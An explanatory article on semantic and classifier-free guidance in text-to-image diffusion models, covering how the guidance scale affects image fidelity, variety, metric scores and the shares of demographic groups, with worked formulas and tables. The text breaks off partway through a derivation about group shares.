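# Semantic guidance for balancing or removing attributes in text-to-image diffusion models, and its cost in image fidelity

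## How a diffusion model makes an image from a prompt, and what is measured

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, which appeared in 2022, is the best-studied open example, and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX are newer ones. These models learn from very large collections of captioned web images. When a prompt doesn't specify something, such as the gender of "a firefighter", their output tends to follow the associations in that data.

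Semantic guidance changes such outcomes during sampling, without changing the trained network. At each denoising step, it adds or subtracts a direction that represents a described concept, such as "female person" or "violence". *SEGA* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name. An operator can use the same arithmetic to spread an attribute evenly over many images or to keep an unwanted concept out of them. Either use can degrade an image or change parts of it that the operator did not intend to change.

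### From random noise to a picture

Most early measurements of semantic guidance come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this type of model to reduce the computation needed for training and sampling. An autoencoder, a pair of networks for compressing and reconstructing images, maps each picture to a smaller array of numbers called the latent, where all the denoising happens. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and outputs four channels. This reduces a 512 × 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

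Generation starts from a latent filled with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. An integer called the seed determines these numbers, so the same seed always gives the same starting noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The denoising network uses the prompt vectors through cross-attention. Each position in the latent takes a weighted average of the vectors, and the weights depend on the latent's current values at that position.

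The denoising network has a single task. In training, the developers mix a clean latent x₀ with random noise ε in a known proportion,

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

and adjust the network until it recovers ε as well as it can from the mixture, the step number t and the text. Its output is the *noise estimate*. All the guidance described here edits or combines noise estimates.

Subtracting the whole estimate from pure noise in one go would give a blur, because the first estimate averages over a great many possible pictures. The sampler therefore removes a little, runs the network again on the result, and repeats. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, write one step of the original sampler, DDPM, as

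zₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (zₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · noise estimate) + σₜ · fresh noise,

where αₜ is a preset constant for the step, ᾱₜ is the product of these constants up to t, and σₜ sets how much new randomness enters. DDPM takes about 1,000 such steps. A later sampler, DDIM, manages with as few as 20 and can leave out the fresh noise, in which case the seed, the prompt and the settings determine the picture completely.

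This repeatability makes before-and-after comparison possible. In *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) generated portraits for more than 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then generated each one again from the same seed with guidance toward one gender added. The timing of an intervention also matters, because the process forms broad structure first and detail later (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*).

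After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass, which loses some detail regardless of the guidance. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, encoded and decoded 4,096 photographs with several autoencoders and compared the results with the originals by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is closer. The original Stable Diffusion autoencoder reached 25.0, SD3's 29.6 and FLUX's 31.1. Guidance may therefore not be the cause when a small face in a Stable Diffusion 1.5 image looks smeared.

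### The score, and the newer flow models

The noise estimate has a second reading, which explains why adding and subtracting such estimates does anything sensible. Picture a probability density over all possible noisy latents, high wherever a latent looks like a noisy version of a real image. The *score* is the gradient of the logarithm of that density. At every point it gives the direction in which the latent becomes more probable fastest. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, state the link:

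noise estimate ≈ −σ × score,

with σ for the current noise level. A case with one number shows it. Suppose the only possible clean value is 0 and σ is 0.5. A noisy value of 1 must then contain 2 units of noise, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. The density is a normal curve around 0 with variance 0.25, its score at 1 is −1/0.25 = −4, and −0.5 × −4 gives the same 2. Predicting noise and finding the way toward more probable images are one task, up to sign and scale.

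SD3 and FLUX.1 use a transformer that processes text and image together. It predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀ along the straight line zₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε between the image x₀ and the noise ε. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes this design for SD3. Because ε = zₜ + (1 − t)v on that line, a velocity can be converted into a noise estimate or a score using known factors. Lai and colleagues show that the same holds for other noise schedules.

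### Classifier-free guidance

Sampling from the prompt's noise estimate alone usually gives pictures that follow the text only loosely. The standard remedy is *classifier-free guidance*, which Ho and Salimans introduced. During training the developers now and then replace the caption with an empty one (10% of the time for the later Stable Diffusion v1 checkpoints), so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a description. The empty text is the *null prompt*. At each sampling step the network produces an estimate for the null prompt and one for the real prompt, and the sampler combines them:

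guided estimate = null + w × (prompt − null).

The *guidance scale* w sets the strength. Take three of the 16,384 numbers in a latent, with invented values:

| Null | Prompt | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 2.45 |
| −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.35 |

At w = 1 the result is plain sampling from the prompt, with no contribution from the null prompt, and at w = 0 the prompt is not used. Above 1 the estimate goes past the prompt's prediction, which *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, describes as actively moving away from the unguided score. The value 7.5 comes from the example code on the Stable Diffusion v1 model card, and it yields numbers that appear in neither prediction. The exception is where the two predictions agree, as in the second row, because changing w then has no effect.

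Papers differ in how they write the scale. Ho and Salimans use (1 + w) × prompt − w × null, and Roos and colleagues follow them, so a scale of 2 in their notation is 3 in the formula above. All scales below use the formula above, where w = 1 means plain sampling.

The difference between the two estimates has a meaning of its own. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption c fits a noisy image z is proportional to p(z|c)/p(z). Taking logarithms and gradients turns this ratio into a difference of scores, and so

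prompt − null ≈ −σ × gradient of log p(c|z).

The subtraction isolates the direction in which the image becomes more recognisable as the thing described. Guidance at scale w aims to sample images with probability proportional to p(z) × p(c|z)ʷ. At w = 7.5, the formula raises recognisability, p(c|z), to the power 7.5, which heavily favours images that clearly fit the caption. Ho and Salimans caution that the derivation assumes exact scores. A network's estimates need not be the gradient of any function, so there is no theoretical guarantee about the result. This caveat applies to every method built on the same subtraction.

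For flow models, the same formula works on velocities. Both predictions use the same latent zₜ, so the zₜ term cancels in the subtraction, and the difference between two noise estimates is (1 − t) times the difference between two velocities. But some released models, including the open FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], have undergone guidance distillation, further training that makes the network output the guided prediction directly. These models don't need a separate null-prompt estimate, so a usable one may not be available for methods that rely on subtracting it.

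### Attributes, group shares and targets

An *attribute* is a property of the depicted person or scene, such as apparent gender, skin tone or age, whose frequency an operator wants to control. The *group share* is the fraction of images for one prompt that show a given value of the attribute. The *target distribution* is the set of shares the operator wants. If a model makes 100 images for the prompt "a doctor" and 30 show women, the group share of women is 30%. If the target is 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points.

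Friedrich and colleagues take *statistical parity* as their definition of fairness. Leaving out the symbol for the image itself, it reads

P(y = 1 | a = 1) = P(y = 1 | a = 0),

where y = 1 means that an image carries the label, say "doctor", and a is the attribute. The equation holds exactly when women make up the same share of the doctor images as of the whole image collection. It leads to 50/50 for each occupation only if the collection as a whole is evenly split, and the even split is an assumption that Friedrich and colleagues state openly. They accept any share within 4 points of 50% as fair. Their method can aim at 70/30 or at a country's workforce statistics just as easily, and people disagree about which target is right.

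A gap from a target also differs from *bias amplification*, which compares a model's output with its training data. Roos and colleagues point out that many claims of amplification use another baseline, such as real-world employment figures, and so do not show whether the model exaggerated the bias in its training data or only reproduced it.

The share of each group among the generated images depends on the prompt, and small changes in wording can shift it considerably. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, used Stable Diffusion to generate the face of "an individual", "a human being", "one person" and "a person". The gender shares differed markedly, even though the phrases mean nearly the same thing. A share measured for "a doctor" therefore can't be assumed to hold for "a portrait of a physician".

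### Counting the groups

Researchers use classifiers to count attributes because labeling tens of thousands of images by hand is impractical. Friedrich and colleagues used FairFace, a network that assigns gender, age and race categories to faces, on 250 images per occupation. Teo and colleagues used CLIP, which can classify an image without special training by comparing it with short descriptions of each group and picking the closest. Roos and colleagues prompted LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, with "Is the person a male?" and allowed only yes or no.

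All of these tools label appearance. A generated person has no identity to report, and the classifier can use only hair, face shape and clothing. Careful papers therefore use the wording "female-appearing". Gender labels are also mostly binary, which Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their study. Their instructions for non-binary appearance gave fragile results.

Before counting images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Roos and colleagues kept only those in which a detector found exactly one face, with confidence above 0.95 and at least 10 pixels from every border. A share calculated after this filtering describes clear single portraits and may not describe everything the prompt produces. Friedrich and colleagues had trouble with the prompt "a photo of the face of a dishwasher" because "dishwasher" also means a machine.

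Classifier mistakes do not cancel out. If a fraction p of the images truly show women, and the classifier labels women correctly with probability A and men with probability B, Teo and colleagues show that the expected measured share is

pA + (1 − p)(1 − B).

If 30 of 100 images of doctors show women, and 90% of the women and 99% of the men are labeled correctly (A = 0.90, B = 0.99), the expected count of women is 27.7. If both accuracies are 97%, the expected count is 31.2, which is closer to an even split than the true count is. Using more images does not reduce the expected error in the percentage of women.

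To measure this error, Teo and colleagues paid people to label generated faces and compared their labels with the classifiers' results. A classifier with about 97% accuracy misjudged the gender share of StyleGAN2, an older face generator, by 4.98% of its true value. When CLIP classified Stable Diffusion images, the error ranged from 1.49% to 9.14%, depending on the prompt. If the true share is 50%, a 9.14% error is 4.6 percentage points, more than the tolerance Friedrich and colleagues allow. Several fairness improvements reported in earlier papers were 2.35% or less, smaller than these errors.

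Teo and colleagues' correction, CLEAM, uses the known accuracies A and B to undo the distortion, and it reduced the error from 4.98% to 0.62%. The correction depends on A and B staying constant, but they may change when guidance makes faces more ambiguous. Friedrich and colleagues saw FairFace become uncertain on less clearly identifiable people under some of their edit instructions.

Chance also adds error. Each image is in effect a random draw that either shows the group or does not, so the count follows a binomial distribution. For 30 women in 100 images, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, the conservative method that Roos and colleagues use, runs from 21% to 40%. The shortfall against 50% is real, but it could be anywhere from 10 to 29 points. Comparing two settings with 100 images each is less precise, because near an even split the difference is uncertain by about 14 points either way.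 With 250 images per occupation, the margin for a single share is about 6 points, so a generator with even odds would land outside the 4-point band roughly one time in five. Friedrich and colleagues' medians over many occupations are therefore firmer evidence than their result for any single occupation. Roos and colleagues counted between 650 and 7,178 images for each setting of Stable Diffusion 2.1, enough to detect shifts of a few points.

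### Measuring the images themselves

No single metric measures both *image fidelity*, which is how realistic and free of artifacts the images are, and *prompt adherence*, which is how well they show what the prompt asks for.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. It passes both through an image-recognition network, summarises each set of features by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and computes

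‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower FID is better. Because FID compares covariances, it gets worse when images lack variety as well as when they look wrong. It needs thousands of images, doesn't measure whether they match their prompts, and cannot rate a single image. Its value also depends on the feature network. Esser and colleagues computed it on CLIP features, so their figures cannot be compared with the usual ones. Balancing can raise FID without making any image worse. If the real photographs of doctors show mostly men, an evenly balanced set of generated images differs more from them than a mostly male set would.

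The CLIP score measures prompt adherence as the similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the prompt, and it needs no reference photographs. It responds to whether the named things are present, much less to their number or arrangement, and hardly to mangled hands. A high CLIP score can also accompany a poor FID. Among the training variants that Esser and colleagues compared on the CC12M dataset, the one with the highest CLIP score, 0.234, had by far the worst FID, 147.69, while the best variants scored near 90.

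CLIP also has gender associations. Friedrich and colleagues found that it places images of male-appearing people closer to science and engineering, and those of female-appearing people closer to arts and caregiving. A gender-balanced set of engineer images might therefore get a slightly lower CLIP score even if it follows the prompt equally well.

An aesthetic score comes from a small model that predicts, from an image's CLIP vector, how human viewers would rate the image. The score does not depend on the prompt, and an attractive image can be unrealistic. It is also not an independent measure for Stable Diffusion, because from version 1-2 on, the developers trained on images that such a predictor had scored above 5.

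Preference models learn from people's choices between pairs of images. HPSv2, a version of CLIP retrained on such choices, agrees with human preferences better than FID does, so Roos and colleagues chose it for Stable Diffusion. But overall preference combines several qualities. Batifol and colleagues observed that raters asked only "which image do you prefer?" often favour over-saturated colours, a dominant central subject and a blurred background. Batifol and colleagues call this look, which strong guidance also tends to produce, "bakeyness". In their tests of FLUX.1 Kontext, they asked separately about prompt following, aesthetics and realism.

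CLIP score, aesthetic score and HPSv2 each rate one image at a time, so a hundred excellent portraits of the same man would score well on all three. When Roos and colleagues raised the number of denoising steps for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the HPSv2 score soon levelled off, but the share of men kept rising, from a low of 94.9% to 98.7%.

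## What the guidance scale does to image quality, variety and prompt adherence

Users of text-to-image models almost always set the guidance scale well above 1. A higher scale makes images sharper and matches them more closely to the prompt. It also makes the images for one prompt more alike, and at high settings it damages them. Semantic guidance works on top of this setting, so judging how much it reduces fidelity requires first knowing what the guidance scale does alone.

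### The distribution that guidance aims at

Let p₀ be the probability density of noisy latents under the null prompt, and p₁ the density under the real prompt. A noise estimate is −σ times a score, and this factor cancels throughout the guidance formula, which leaves

guided score = ∇log p₀ + w × (∇log p₁ − ∇log p₀).

Adding gradients of logarithms corresponds to multiplying densities, and multiplying such a gradient by w corresponds to raising the density to the power w. The right-hand side is therefore the score of a density proportional to

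p₀ × (p₁/p₀)ʷ.

Researchers call this the *tilted distribution*, which is another way of writing p(z) × p(c|z)ʷ. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, write it with two densities so that p₀ need not come from a null prompt. Two of the remedies below depend on this.

Invented numbers show how strongly the exponent concentrates the samples. Suppose that plain sampling for "a castle" gives fairy-tale castles 60% of the time and ruins 40%. Fairy-tale castles are 100 times as common under this prompt as under the null prompt. Ruins also turn up with many other captions, so they are only 40 times as common. In the tilted distribution, the odds of a fairy-tale castle against a ruin are

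(60/40) × (100/40)ʷ⁻¹.

Their share rises from 60% at w = 1 to 79% at w = 2, 90% at w = 3 and 99.8% at w = 7.5. The exponent acts only on the ratio p₁/p₀, so if the ruins had the higher ratio, they would be in the majority by w = 2 despite starting at 40%. Guidance concentrates samples on what is most distinctive of the prompt, which can also shift the shares of groups of people, as the next section describes. Ho and Salimans saw the same concentration in a two-dimensional example with three classes, where raising the scale moved each class's samples away from the other classes and into a smaller region.

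Karras and colleagues give a second reason why guided images look better. Training penalises a model heavily for giving any training image too little probability, so the model spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces strange, broken images. The null-prompt estimate is even worse because it has to cover every subject at once. EDM2-S, a small model trained on the labelled photo collection ImageNet, has an FID of 2.56 with a class label and 11.67 without one. The ratio p₁/p₀ therefore tends to fall with distance from realistic images, so guidance pulls samples toward realism as well as toward the prompt.

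### Why samplers do not reach it

Sampling from the tilted distribution requires tilting the densities of clean images and then adding noise. Guidance instead tilts densities that already contain noise, which gives a different result. Suppose the clean densities are normal curves centered on 0, with variance 4 for the null prompt and 1 for the real prompt, and w is 3. The tilted curve has an inverse variance of 3/1 − 2/4 = 2.5, so its variance is 0.4, and adding noise of variance 1 raises it to 1.4. Guidance combines the noisy curves, whose variances are 5 and 2, so the inverse variance is 3/2 − 2/5 = 1.1 and the variance is about 0.91. At this noise level, guidance therefore confines the latents to a narrower range than the correct one.

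Better networks would not stop guidance from reducing variety, because the loss occurs even with exact scores. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a one-dimensional example where the prompt's distribution has two peaks. Guidance with w = 6 pushed the samples far outside the distribution during the early, noisy steps, and one peak disappeared almost entirely from the results. Switching guidance off for those steps restored both peaks.

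The outcome also depends on the sampler, so a comparison between two guidance scales is fair only if the sampler stays the same. According to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), guided DDPM and guided DDIM produce different distributions, and neither is the tilted one. Bradley and Nakkiran, in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024), explain that one could reach the tilted distribution with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a sample a little way along the score and adds fresh noise, but this is impractically slow for many distributions of interest. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation, which generates an image with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adds noise and removes it under guidance. Ordinary image generators use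 neither method, so the tilted distribution predicts the direction of the effect of w better than its size.

### The trade-off in numbers

Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on ImageNet models that take a class label instead of a caption. Besides FID they used the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the whole set covers many classes. For their 128 × 128 model with 256 denoising steps, and 50,000 images per setting, they obtained:

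| w | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

A little guidance improved both the FID and the Inception Score. By w = 2 the FID was worse than without guidance, although the Inception Score had more than tripled. Individual images became easier to recognise, while the set covered less of the real variety. On 64 × 64 images the best FID came at an even lower scale, w = 1.1. Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours at w = 4 and warned that lost variety could do harm where parts of the data are underrepresented.

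Text-to-image models gain more from guidance because their unguided images are much weaker. In *DICE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared w = 1 with w = 5 on four of these models, using captions from the COCO photo collection. HPS v2.1 is a version of the preference model HPSv2, applied here to photographic prompts. DreamShaper is a fine-tuned variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and SDXL is a larger model from the same family.

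| Model | FID, w = 1 → 5 | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | HPS v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.80 → 22.04 | 21.99 → 30.22 | 5.03 → 5.36 | 19.41 → 24.62 |
| DreamShaper | 24.17 → 30.35 | 27.22 → 30.50 | 5.74 → 5.87 | 23.56 → 27.62 |
| SDXL | 61.19 → 23.95 | 21.92 → 32.10 | 5.59 → 5.60 | 18.74 → 26.51 |
| PixArt-α | 41.74 → 38.39 | 25.30 → 30.67 | 6.11 → 6.03 | 23.63 → 28.97 |

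CLIP score and HPS rose for every model. FID improved greatly for SDXL but got worse for DreamShaper, whose fine-tuning had probably narrowed its output before any guidance. The best scale for one model can therefore be too high for a closely related one, and CLIP score or HPS alone would not show this. Guidance also doubles the computation.

Above ordinary settings, raising the guidance scale eventually stops improving prompt adherence but continues to reduce variety. *Guidance Matters* (2026) tests SDXL at scales from w = 5.5 to w = 10 on OneIG-Bench, which scores adherence and variety separately. The alignment score rose from 0.564 to 0.594 by w = 8 and then stayed flat, while the diversity score fell at every step, from 0.440 to 0.404. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), Stable Diffusion 1.4 lost variety as the scale rose from 3.5 to the usual 7.5, as measured by recall (the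 fraction of real images that have a close counterpart among the generated ones) and the Vendi score (an estimate of how many distinct images a set contains).

### What goes wrong at high scales

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that SDXL's compositions at w = 16 drifted toward a few "template images" for each prompt, with unnaturally strong colours. Karras and colleagues raised the scale for individual images from ImageNet models and saw an unusual palace turn into an idealised one. Both observations fit the tilted distribution, but the strong colours need a further explanation.

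Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, traced the colours to one part of the guidance term. At any step, a noise estimate can be converted into an estimate of the clean image by subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling. Call these estimates D(prompt) and D(null). Guidance has the same form for them:

guided = D(prompt) + (w − 1) × Δ, where Δ = D(prompt) − D(null).

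Any such difference splits into a part parallel to D(prompt) and a part perpendicular to it. Adding a multiple of D(prompt) to itself just scales up all its values, like turning up the contrast on a photograph. If the parallel part is 2% as long as D(prompt) and points the same way, then at w = 15 it multiplies the estimate by 1 + 14 × 0.02 = 1.28, with a similar effect at every step. Sadat and colleagues found that applying only the parallel part made images more saturated but hardly improved their quality, while applying only the perpendicular part improved quality without oversaturating them.

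### Remedies, and what each changes in the formula

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues kept the guidance term unchanged but limited the noise levels at which it applies. Their scale equals w while the noise level σ lies between a lower and an upper limit, and equals 1 otherwise. Guidance reduced variety at high noise and made little difference at low noise. On EDM2-XXL, the largest model of its family, the best setting used guidance in only 6 of 32 steps, with w = 2.0. It improved FID to 1.40, from 1.81 with the best constant scale of 1.2. On DiT, an ImageNet model built on a transformer, FID fell from 3.04 to 2.40. Most of the gain came from recall, while precision, the fraction of generated images that resemble real ones, was nearly unchanged.

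For SDXL, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the guidance interval by eye, applying w = 16 in half the steps. The images kept more of their variety and natural colour, and sampling was over 20% faster. But the interval is another setting to tune, and *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) reports that this was difficult on SD3, SD3.5 and FLUX. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tested switching guidance on or off at one step at a time, which consistently underestimated the harm, apparently because it builds up over consecutive steps.

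Sadat and colleagues' method, *adaptive projected guidance* (APG), edits Δ itself. It multiplies the parallel part by a factor η, usually close to 0, and keeps the perpendicular part. It then shortens Δ if its length exceeds a set radius, and subtracts a fraction of the differences from earlier steps. The projection has to use clean-image estimates. Applied to noise estimates, it gave pictures almost identical to those of ordinary guidance. The following results compare the two methods at the same high scale, with saturation averaged over all pixels on a scale from 0 to 1:

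| Model and scale | FID, ordinary → APG | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, w = 4 | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, w = 10 | 27.53 → 22.21 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.27 |
| SDXL, w = 15 | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

On SDXL, the colours improved much more than the variety did. A test of the separate components on EDM2-S shows why the two can change separately. Removing the projection raised saturation from 0.33 to 0.37 but barely changed FID. Removing the limit on length left saturation near 0.34 but raised FID from 6.49 to 7.93 and lowered recall to 0.56. The loss of variety therefore depends mostly on how far guidance moves the estimate, while the colours depend more on the direction.

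A different approach replaces the null-prompt estimate. In *autoguidance*, the method of Karras and colleagues, both estimates use the same prompt, and the second one comes from a smaller and less-trained version of the model:

guided = weak model + w × (good model − weak model).

The two models make similar errors, larger in the weak one, so their difference points away from those errors. Since both aim at the same images, the difference contains little that would push samples toward a stereotype of the prompt. On ImageNet at 512 × 512, the best FID for each method was:

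| Method | EDM2-S | EDM2-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Ordinary guidance | 2.23 | 1.81 |
| Limited interval | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 1.25 |

To test the explanation, Karras and colleagues damaged EDM2-S by randomly switching off 5% of the internal signals in the main model and 10% in the guiding model, which gave FIDs of 4.98 and 15.00. Guiding one with the other restored an FID of 2.55, as good as the undamaged model. When the two models had different kinds of damage, guidance did not help. The experiment supports the claim that shared errors matter. It also means that the weaker model must have the same kinds of error as the main one, which is a practical obstacle because developers of large text-to-image models rarely release early, smaller snapshots. Karras and colleagues could show the effect on only one such large model, DeepFloyd IF, through example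 images. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes getting the weak estimate from the main model by randomly switching off signals during sampling, although Karras and colleagues had tried without success to make a guiding model by artificially degrading an intact one.

Han, Zhang and Wang, in *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR conference, keep a single model and weaken the prompt. They argue that a prompt and an empty text differ in too many ways at once, so the difference mixes content with style and layout. Their method passes the prompt through the text encoder and then replaces the vectors of its meaningful words with those of the null prompt. It keeps the vectors of padding and other special tokens, which have absorbed a general sense of the whole sentence. The formula becomes

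guided = D(prompt) + (w − 1) × (D(prompt) − D(degraded prompt)).

Han and colleagues tested this on 5,000 COCO captions. They used a model to compute a VQA score, which measures whether the image shows what the caption describes.

| Model | FID, ordinary → degraded | CLIP score | VQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 35.69 → 34.05 | 31.73 → 32.00 | 91.44 → 92.40 |
| SD3.5 | 34.56 → 33.07 | 31.85 → 31.96 | 91.94 → 92.61 |
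| FLUX.1-dev | 38.55 → 37.11 | 31.20 → 31.21 | 90.31 → 90.62 |
| Qwen-Image | 42.45 → 39.02 | 32.11 → 32.31 | 93.66 → 93.93 |

The gains are consistent but small, though they were larger on prompts that depend on fine distinctions. On the part of GenAI-Bench that tests differentiation, SD3.5's score rose from 75.10 to 78.74. FLUX.1-dev gained little in adherence, which Han and colleagues attribute to its guidance distillation, since that leaves less for guidance at sampling time to improve. Their diagnosis also matters for semantic guidance, because a concept direction starts from the same null prompt and can contain the same mixture of unrelated features.

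None of these remedies has replaced ordinary guidance. *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) compared eight methods on SD3.5 Medium and FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base, using one fixed protocol for each model. Only a few gains exceeded the study's reference margins, none of them on the main measures for FLUX.2, and the best method varied by benchmark.

### Preference scores rise while images degrade

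*Guidance Matters* examines whether the measures themselves favour strong guidance. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", SDXL images received these HPS v2 scores:

| w | 5.5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 31.45 | 32.23 | 32.57 | 32.60 |

The score kept rising even though the images at the top of the range were visibly oversaturated. Over a larger set of prompts, HPS v2, CLIP score and a second preference model, ImageReward, tended to rise between w = 5.5 and w = 20, but the aesthetic score and the preference model PickScore did not.

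HPS v2 scores rise with the guidance scale w partly because colours get stronger and partly because images match the prompt better. In a test that changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs from COCO, HPS v2 rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and so did ImageReward. Models trained on human raters' choices reflect the raters' preference for strong colours. On GenEval, which checks whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position, SDXL scored 55.8% at w = 5.5 and 59.6% at w = 14.1, but only 56.5% at w = 16.1.

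SDXL's FID was worse at higher guidance scales, while its HPS v2 score was better. On 30,000 COCO captions, FID was 13.56 at w = 5.5, 16.07 at w = 9.0 and 14.21 at w = 10.8. HPS v2 was 28.73 at the lowest scale and above 29.2 at the other two. FID was unexpectedly higher at w = 9.0 than at w = 10.8, so these results are better evidence that FID rises with guidance than of how much it rises.

This bias can make a new guidance method look good merely because it strengthens guidance. To detect that, *Guidance Matters* defines the *effective guidance scale*. Take a method's final noise estimate at one step, subtract the null-prompt estimate, and find how much of the result lies along the ordinary guidance direction:

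effective scale = ⟨method − null, prompt − null⟩ / ‖prompt − null‖².

The angle brackets stand for multiplying matching entries and adding the products. With ordinary guidance, the result is w. For another method, removing the part that lies along ordinary guidance leaves the method's own contribution, which is perpendicular to ordinary guidance. Suppose three entries of the null-prompt estimate are (0.20, −0.10, 0.40) and those of the prompt's estimate are (0.50, −0.10, 0.30), a difference of (0.30, 0, −0.10). A method that outputs (2.70, 0.30, −0.10) has an effective scale of 0.80/0.10 = 8, whatever its nominal setting, and its own contribution is (0.10, 0.40, 0.30). The study averages the effective scale over all steps.

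Its test procedure, GA-Eval, then compares the method with ordinary guidance at the usual scale and with ordinary guidance at the method's effective scale. The table gives the results for SDXL on 3,200 prompts, with a usual scale of 5.5. A cell such as "91 → 72" means that the method won 91% of comparisons at the usual scale and 72% at the effective scale. The average covers HPS v2, ImageReward, PickScore, the aesthetic score and CLIP score.

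| Method | Effective scale | Wins by HPS v2 (%) | Average wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91 → 72 | 70 → 62 |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83 → 66 | 61 → 53 |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80 → 64 | 60 → 53 |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68 → 65 | 53 → 51 |
| SEG | 6.1 | 70 → 66 | 52 → 49 |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67 → 47 | 56 → 48 |
| FreeU | 7.4 | 63 → 50 | 47 → 42 |
| APG | 13.3 | 18 → 19 | 41 → 41 |

Much of the apparent advantage came from stronger guidance. Only Z-Sampling, which alternates denoising with steps that add noise back under weaker guidance, kept a clear lead on average, but its FID on COCO, 17.32, was worse than that of ordinary guidance at either scale. TDG is a useful control because the researchers designed it to exploit the bias. It randomly blanks out half the words in the prompt to get a weak estimate, then guides away from that estimate. On HPS v2, TDG beat ordinary guidance at the usual scale but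 lost to it at the matched scale.

The opposite error occurs with APG, which lowers saturation by design. It improved FID and recall in Sadat and colleagues' tests at equal scales, yet won only 18% of the comparisons scored by HPS v2. GA-Eval covered three methods on SD3.5, and none won more than half the comparisons on average, even against the usual scale of 4.5. This is apparently because a stronger base model leaves less room for improvement.

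### What this means for claims about steering

Semantic guidance adds a second difference, concept − null, to the guided estimate. Unless it is perpendicular to prompt − null, part of it acts as ordinary guidance. By the formula above, adding s × (concept − null) changes the effective scale by

s × ⟨concept − null, prompt − null⟩ / ‖prompt − null‖².

If the two differences are equally long and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, adding the concept with s = 5 raises the effective scale from 7.5 to 9, and subtracting it with the same strength lowers the scale to 6. The differences for a pair such as "a firefighter" and "female person" are likely to overlap somewhat, since both phrases describe people and both differences start from the empty text.

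A steered set of images could therefore keep or even improve its HPS v2 or CLIP score while its colours saturate and its variety shrinks. In the subtracting case, a lower score could reflect weaker guidance rather than damage. To show that steering leaves quality unharmed, a study would have to compare steered and unsteered images at the same effective scale and sampler settings. It would also need measures that respond to the known failures, such as saturation, recall and human ratings of realism. Even then, if the guidance scale has already reduced the variety of the unsteered images and made their colours less natural, a steered set can match them and still be poor.

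## How the guidance scale changes the share of each group

Raising the guidance scale usually makes a prompt's most common group even more common. If most images of doctors at a low scale show men, a higher scale tends to produce even fewer women. The tilted distribution predicts this, but also that the minority will sometimes grow instead. Experiments show both outcomes, but the shifts are much smaller than the simplest version of the theory predicts.

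### Two groups in the tilted distribution

Let p be the share of women among a prompt's images at w = 1, and q their share under the null prompt. Assume for now that only gender matters, so that the density ratio p₁/p₀ is p/q for every image of a woman and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for every image of a man. The tilted distribution then gives the two groups these weights:

women: q × (p/q)ʷ

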